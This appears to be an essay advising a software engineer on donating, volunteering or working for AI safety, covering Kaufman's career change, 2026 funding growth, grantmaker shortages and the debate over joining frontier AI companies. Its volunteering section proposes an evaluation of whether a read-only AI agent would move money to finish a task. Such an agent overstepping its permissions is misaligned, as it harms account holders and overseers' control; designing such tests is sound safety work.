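It also assumes that the community has no other source of money and that any number of people can do direct work. Suppose a foundation offers to pay everyone's wages. All 60 people could then do direct work and produce 120 units, so nobody would need to earn to give. But if the field has only 30 posts, the Carlies should take them, and the Daves' donations would add nothing unless they paid for something the foundation wouldn't. AI safety has moved towards this second case, with plenty of money and too few supervisors.

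### Jeff Kaufman's move from Google

According to his CV, Jeff Kaufman worked as a software engineer at Google from 2012 to early 2017, then spent about six months at Wave writing software for mobile money transfers. He returned to Google in September 2017 so that he could donate. In *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory*, Kaufman (2022) recalls that he doubted even then that earning to give was where he could do the most good, but he hadn't found anything else that suited him. He has since said that he usually gives away 50%.

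In late March 2022, he reconsidered after talking with friends, one of whom worked at 80,000 Hours and suggested he work on preventing pandemics. He read about the field, asked people in it for advice, and by May was talking seriously to three organisations. He gave notice on 24 May, chose between them on 4 June and started his new job on 13 June, about 11 weeks after the first conversation.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory collects wastewater and sequences the genetic material in it to catch new pandemics early. Kaufman had long been sceptical of work on preventing human extinction because people got so little feedback on whether they were succeeding. He thought some pandemic projects had solved this problem, and he had found one in Boston that he could work on in person. He also said that funding within effective altruism had grown, which made his donations less important.

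His career shows that someone can donate first and do direct work later, and that the direct work doesn't have to be in AI safety. It is weaker evidence that his years at Google made him better at his new job. He wrote that his knowledge of online advertising wasn't especially useful for doing good. His experience managing four engineers probably helped more, since he now co-leads a team.

He had about ten years of experience by 2022, and friends who could introduce him to employers. He resigned before choosing a job, but only once he had three strong options. A backend engineer with three years of experience and fewer contacts shouldn't expect to move in 11 weeks. They could still follow his example by staying in touch with people who do direct work, which also reduces the risk of drift.

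### How the new money changes a donation

Kaufman's argument about funding applies even more strongly to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its technical safety team made over $150 million of the 2025 grants, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

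Other funders are growing too. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, add up to about $550 million in funding for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Longview Philanthropy may go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million.

If the next dollar does half as much good each time total funding doubles, a donation in 2026 would achieve about 30% of what it would have in 2025 (550 / 1,800 = 0.31). The real fall is probably smaller, because the field also has more organisations and can spend more on computing. But the engineer's $24,000 is only about 1/75,000 of the field's expected funding, so to make much difference it has to go somewhere the large funders have missed.

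Anthropic's staff and founders may soon give far more. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of donations that depend on the share price. The first two values in the table use the price on 23 November.

| Source | Value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | No timetable for giving the money away |
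| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | About $70 billion | Many employees can't give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the sale price of $83 | The founders can change their minds, and they face the longest wait to sell |

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If 1% of the money in the first two rows did, that would be $1.4 billion, almost as much as the bulletin's forecast for the whole field in 2026. But employees who put shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity, have no deadline to give the money to charities. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities working on problems from global health to animal welfare also hope for a share.

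If the money does come, a donation made before it arrives should be worth more. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagines a charity that expects $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000 to give and could split it evenly between the two years. Moving the second $100,000 forward raises this year's total by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, while giving it next year would raise that year's total by only 1%. Early money also gives an organisation time to hire people who will help it spend later donations well.

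This is a good reason for a committed donor to give before spring 2027. It is a weaker reason for the backend engineer if they plan to change jobs, because $24,000 is two thirds of their runway. Spending it on their own attempt might do more good than covering 19 days of someone else's salary.

The new money won't reach every cause equally. A reader of Kaufman's article made this point about campaigns to pause AI development, for example. Anthropic's match also covers only gifts to charities, which excludes many political groups. US law limits how much each person can give to a candidate, so small donors are at less of a disadvantage when giving to candidates. Still, Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so political work isn't short of money in general.

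### What a shortage of grantmakers means for small donors

Large funders can't spend this money without people to decide where it should go. In May 2026, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new recruit would probably direct over $30 million in their first year. The foundation had extended its hiring deadline because too few people had applied. When a good candidate turned down an offer, the foundation often hired nobody instead.

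A grantmaker who directs $30 million a year directs about $17,000 per hour of work. At that rate, a $24,000 grant would justify less than an hour and a half of investigation, including reading the application and checking references. A small donor who already knows the applicant can fund projects that would take a foundation too long to assess.

One commenter doubted that a lack of grantmakers could explain unspent money, since he could name five well-known organisations that could each use another $10 million. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires people for a month or two to study the field, then distributes millions of dollars on their advice. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works.

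The grantmaker replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons, and each has a different meaning for the engineer's donation.

- **The organisation wants other donors.** An evaluation group may want to show that it doesn't depend on one foundation. The engineer's money is then worth more to it than the same amount from Coefficient Giving.
- **More money would help, but not enough to meet the foundation's standard.** The engineer should give only if they disagree with that judgement or have fewer good alternatives.
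- **The foundation hasn't had time to look again.** The donation helps now, but the foundation might have filled the gap a few months later, so the engineer has mainly brought the money forward.

The grantmaker added that the new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting people to start new organisations. This takes much longer than approving applications, which helps explain why a foundation with a billion dollars can still need staff. It is also a reason for the engineer to consider grantmaking, although another reader pointed out that the recent graduates the grantmaker had named as successful recruits all went to Harvard or Oxford.

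### Helping in spare time

Volunteering five hours a week adds up to about 250 hours a year, or six weeks of full-time work. An organisation may not benefit, though, if the volunteer needs a lot of guidance. A junior employee who needs three hours of guidance in a 40-hour week does about 13 hours of work for each hour of a supervisor's time, while a volunteer who needs one hour in a five-hour week does only five. The engineer should therefore look for work they can do almost alone.

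**Open-source tools** usually meet that condition, because anyone can read the code and the list of known bugs. The engineer could improve software that several safety teams use to test models. AI agents can now fix many well-described bugs, so more small fixes may mostly create work for whoever reviews them. The engineer would probably help more by becoming a reviewer or maintaining a neglected part of the code for a year.

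**Evaluations** let engineers use knowledge from their own industry. Someone who works on payments could test whether an AI agent that is only allowed to read accounts will try to move money when that would help it finish a task. They would need fake accounts and a computer cut off from any real system. Before building the test, they should ask a research team whether it would be useful, because it will have little effect if nobody runs it.

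**Security advice** may be the best use of a few hours for someone with the right experience. A non-profit with ten staff might have nobody who knows which accounts can reach its confidential data. The Google engineer who estimated the cost of leaving also gave a volunteer group an hour's training on setting up a security team. But a security review helps only if someone at the organisation makes the recommended changes, and an organisation that handles unreleased models may be unable to give a volunteer access.

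**Other volunteering** includes helping to run a local course or answering questions from people who want to enter the field. It uses less of the engineer's technical skill but can show them whether they enjoy field-building.

One person involved in hiring at a safety organisation wrote that it had recently turned away many good applicants, and that a lot of them could do useful work unpaid. This person had seen good evaluations by independent researchers working in their own time. The view is convenient for an employer because unpaid work costs it nothing, and many people can't afford to work for free. Unpaid work is more attractive to an engineer who has a salary and can do it in their spare time. It produces something useful even if they never change jobs, and it gives an employer something to judge if they apply. They should first check whether their contract gives their company ownership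 of code they write at home.

### The case for joining a frontier AI company

Staff at a frontier AI company can study models before release and change how the company trains and protects them. Outsiders usually have only the access the company gives them. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay critical of Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued when he co-founded the company that it should build models close to the best available because researchers needed them to study the most important safety problems.

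The engineer would also gain large-scale experience that small non-profits can't provide. Coefficient Giving believes many people now at frontier AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects, and has launched a programme to find and fund founders. This supports joining such a company to learn and then leaving, though the foundation has an interest in persuading people to start projects it can fund.

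High pay makes larger donations possible. Canelakes reports that Anthropic matches pledged shares one for one for newer employees and three for one for those who have been there longer. A newer employee who pledges $50,000 in shares directs $100,000 to charity, about four times what the backend engineer could give at 20%. The value of the gift depends on the share price, which fell by 8.5% on the second day of trading.

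Staff may also influence safety practice. An engineer who designs a model's access controls can make the model harder to steal. Someone in a junior product job has much less influence and may find it hard to transfer to safety work.

### The case against

The most serious objection to working at an AI company is that the engineer might help dangerous AI arrive sooner. 80,000 Hours warned about this in 2022, although the experts it consulted thought that most jobs outside safety teams probably did no harm. Their view is less convincing now, because a better coding product can also speed up the company's own AI research.

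AsiaOne puts Anthropic's workforce at 5,300. As a crude estimate, if progress were proportional to the number of staff, one average employee would bring the company's work forward by about 1.7 hours each year (365 × 24 / 5,300). If someone else would have done half of that work anyway, hiring the engineer brings it forward by about 50 minutes a year. Even this may be too high, because chips and money also drive progress, though an exceptional engineer could have a much larger effect.

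By the same method, one more person in a safety field of 1,100 adds about eight hours' worth of the whole field's work each year. So an engineer who works mainly on safety could speed up AI slightly and still do more good than harm. An engineer in a product job would need another justification, such as donations or a realistic plan to move.

Some safety work also helps companies build better products. Training a model to follow instructions reliably can prevent accidents, but it also makes the model easier to sell, so the company might have paid for the work even if it had no concern about catastrophe. Such work can still be useful, but the engineer should ask what the team would do if a safety measure made the product slower or less popular. Work that the company would otherwise neglect is more likely to justify the downsides of helping the company.

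Employees may also find it harder to judge their employer fairly. Someone whose savings are mostly in company shares stands to lose money if the company slows down, which gives them a reason not to conclude that it should. Their colleagues have the same incentive, and people who strongly disagree with the company are more likely to leave. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that people disagree about whether the coming donations will be good for the recipients. A critic might worry that the recipients will also become less willing to criticise the company.

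*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* uses Anthropic's history to show how far a company can move from its early aims. Amodei had said Anthropic shouldn't race ahead of rivals or build excitement about giant models. By February 2026, it was worth $380 billion and was developing AI that could do more and more of its own programming. It had also dropped from its safety policy what many people had understood as a promise to pause development if the risks became too high.

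The company's defenders can point to its statement that it would slow down or pause if its main competitors verifiably did the same. In one forum discussion, a reader took this as a sign that its leaders sincerely prefer slower progress. Another thought the leaders' behaviour was consistent with trying to placate people worried about safety while continuing to race. An employee would have better information about whether the leaders are sincere, but also a stronger motive to believe they are.

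### Choosing a job rather than a company

Neither side of the debate over working at AI companies has measured how much a typical employee changes a company's safety practice or speeds up its research. An engineer can learn more by looking at a particular job. The case for protecting a model from theft or testing it for dangerous behaviour is much stronger than the case for building a product feature in the hope of transferring later. Someone who believes that all frontier development is too dangerous may reasonably refuse both kinds of work.

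People can also join for a limited time. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to spend one year at Anthropic, where he would continue his research on attacks against machine learning systems. He was an established researcher with plenty of options, but a less experienced engineer can also set a date to review the decision.

Before accepting a job at an AI company, the engineer could write down what they expect to achieve in the first year and what would make them resign, such as the company moving them from security to product work. They could give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI. They should also keep a year's living expenses in cash and budget as though their company shares were worth nothing, so that they can afford to leave.
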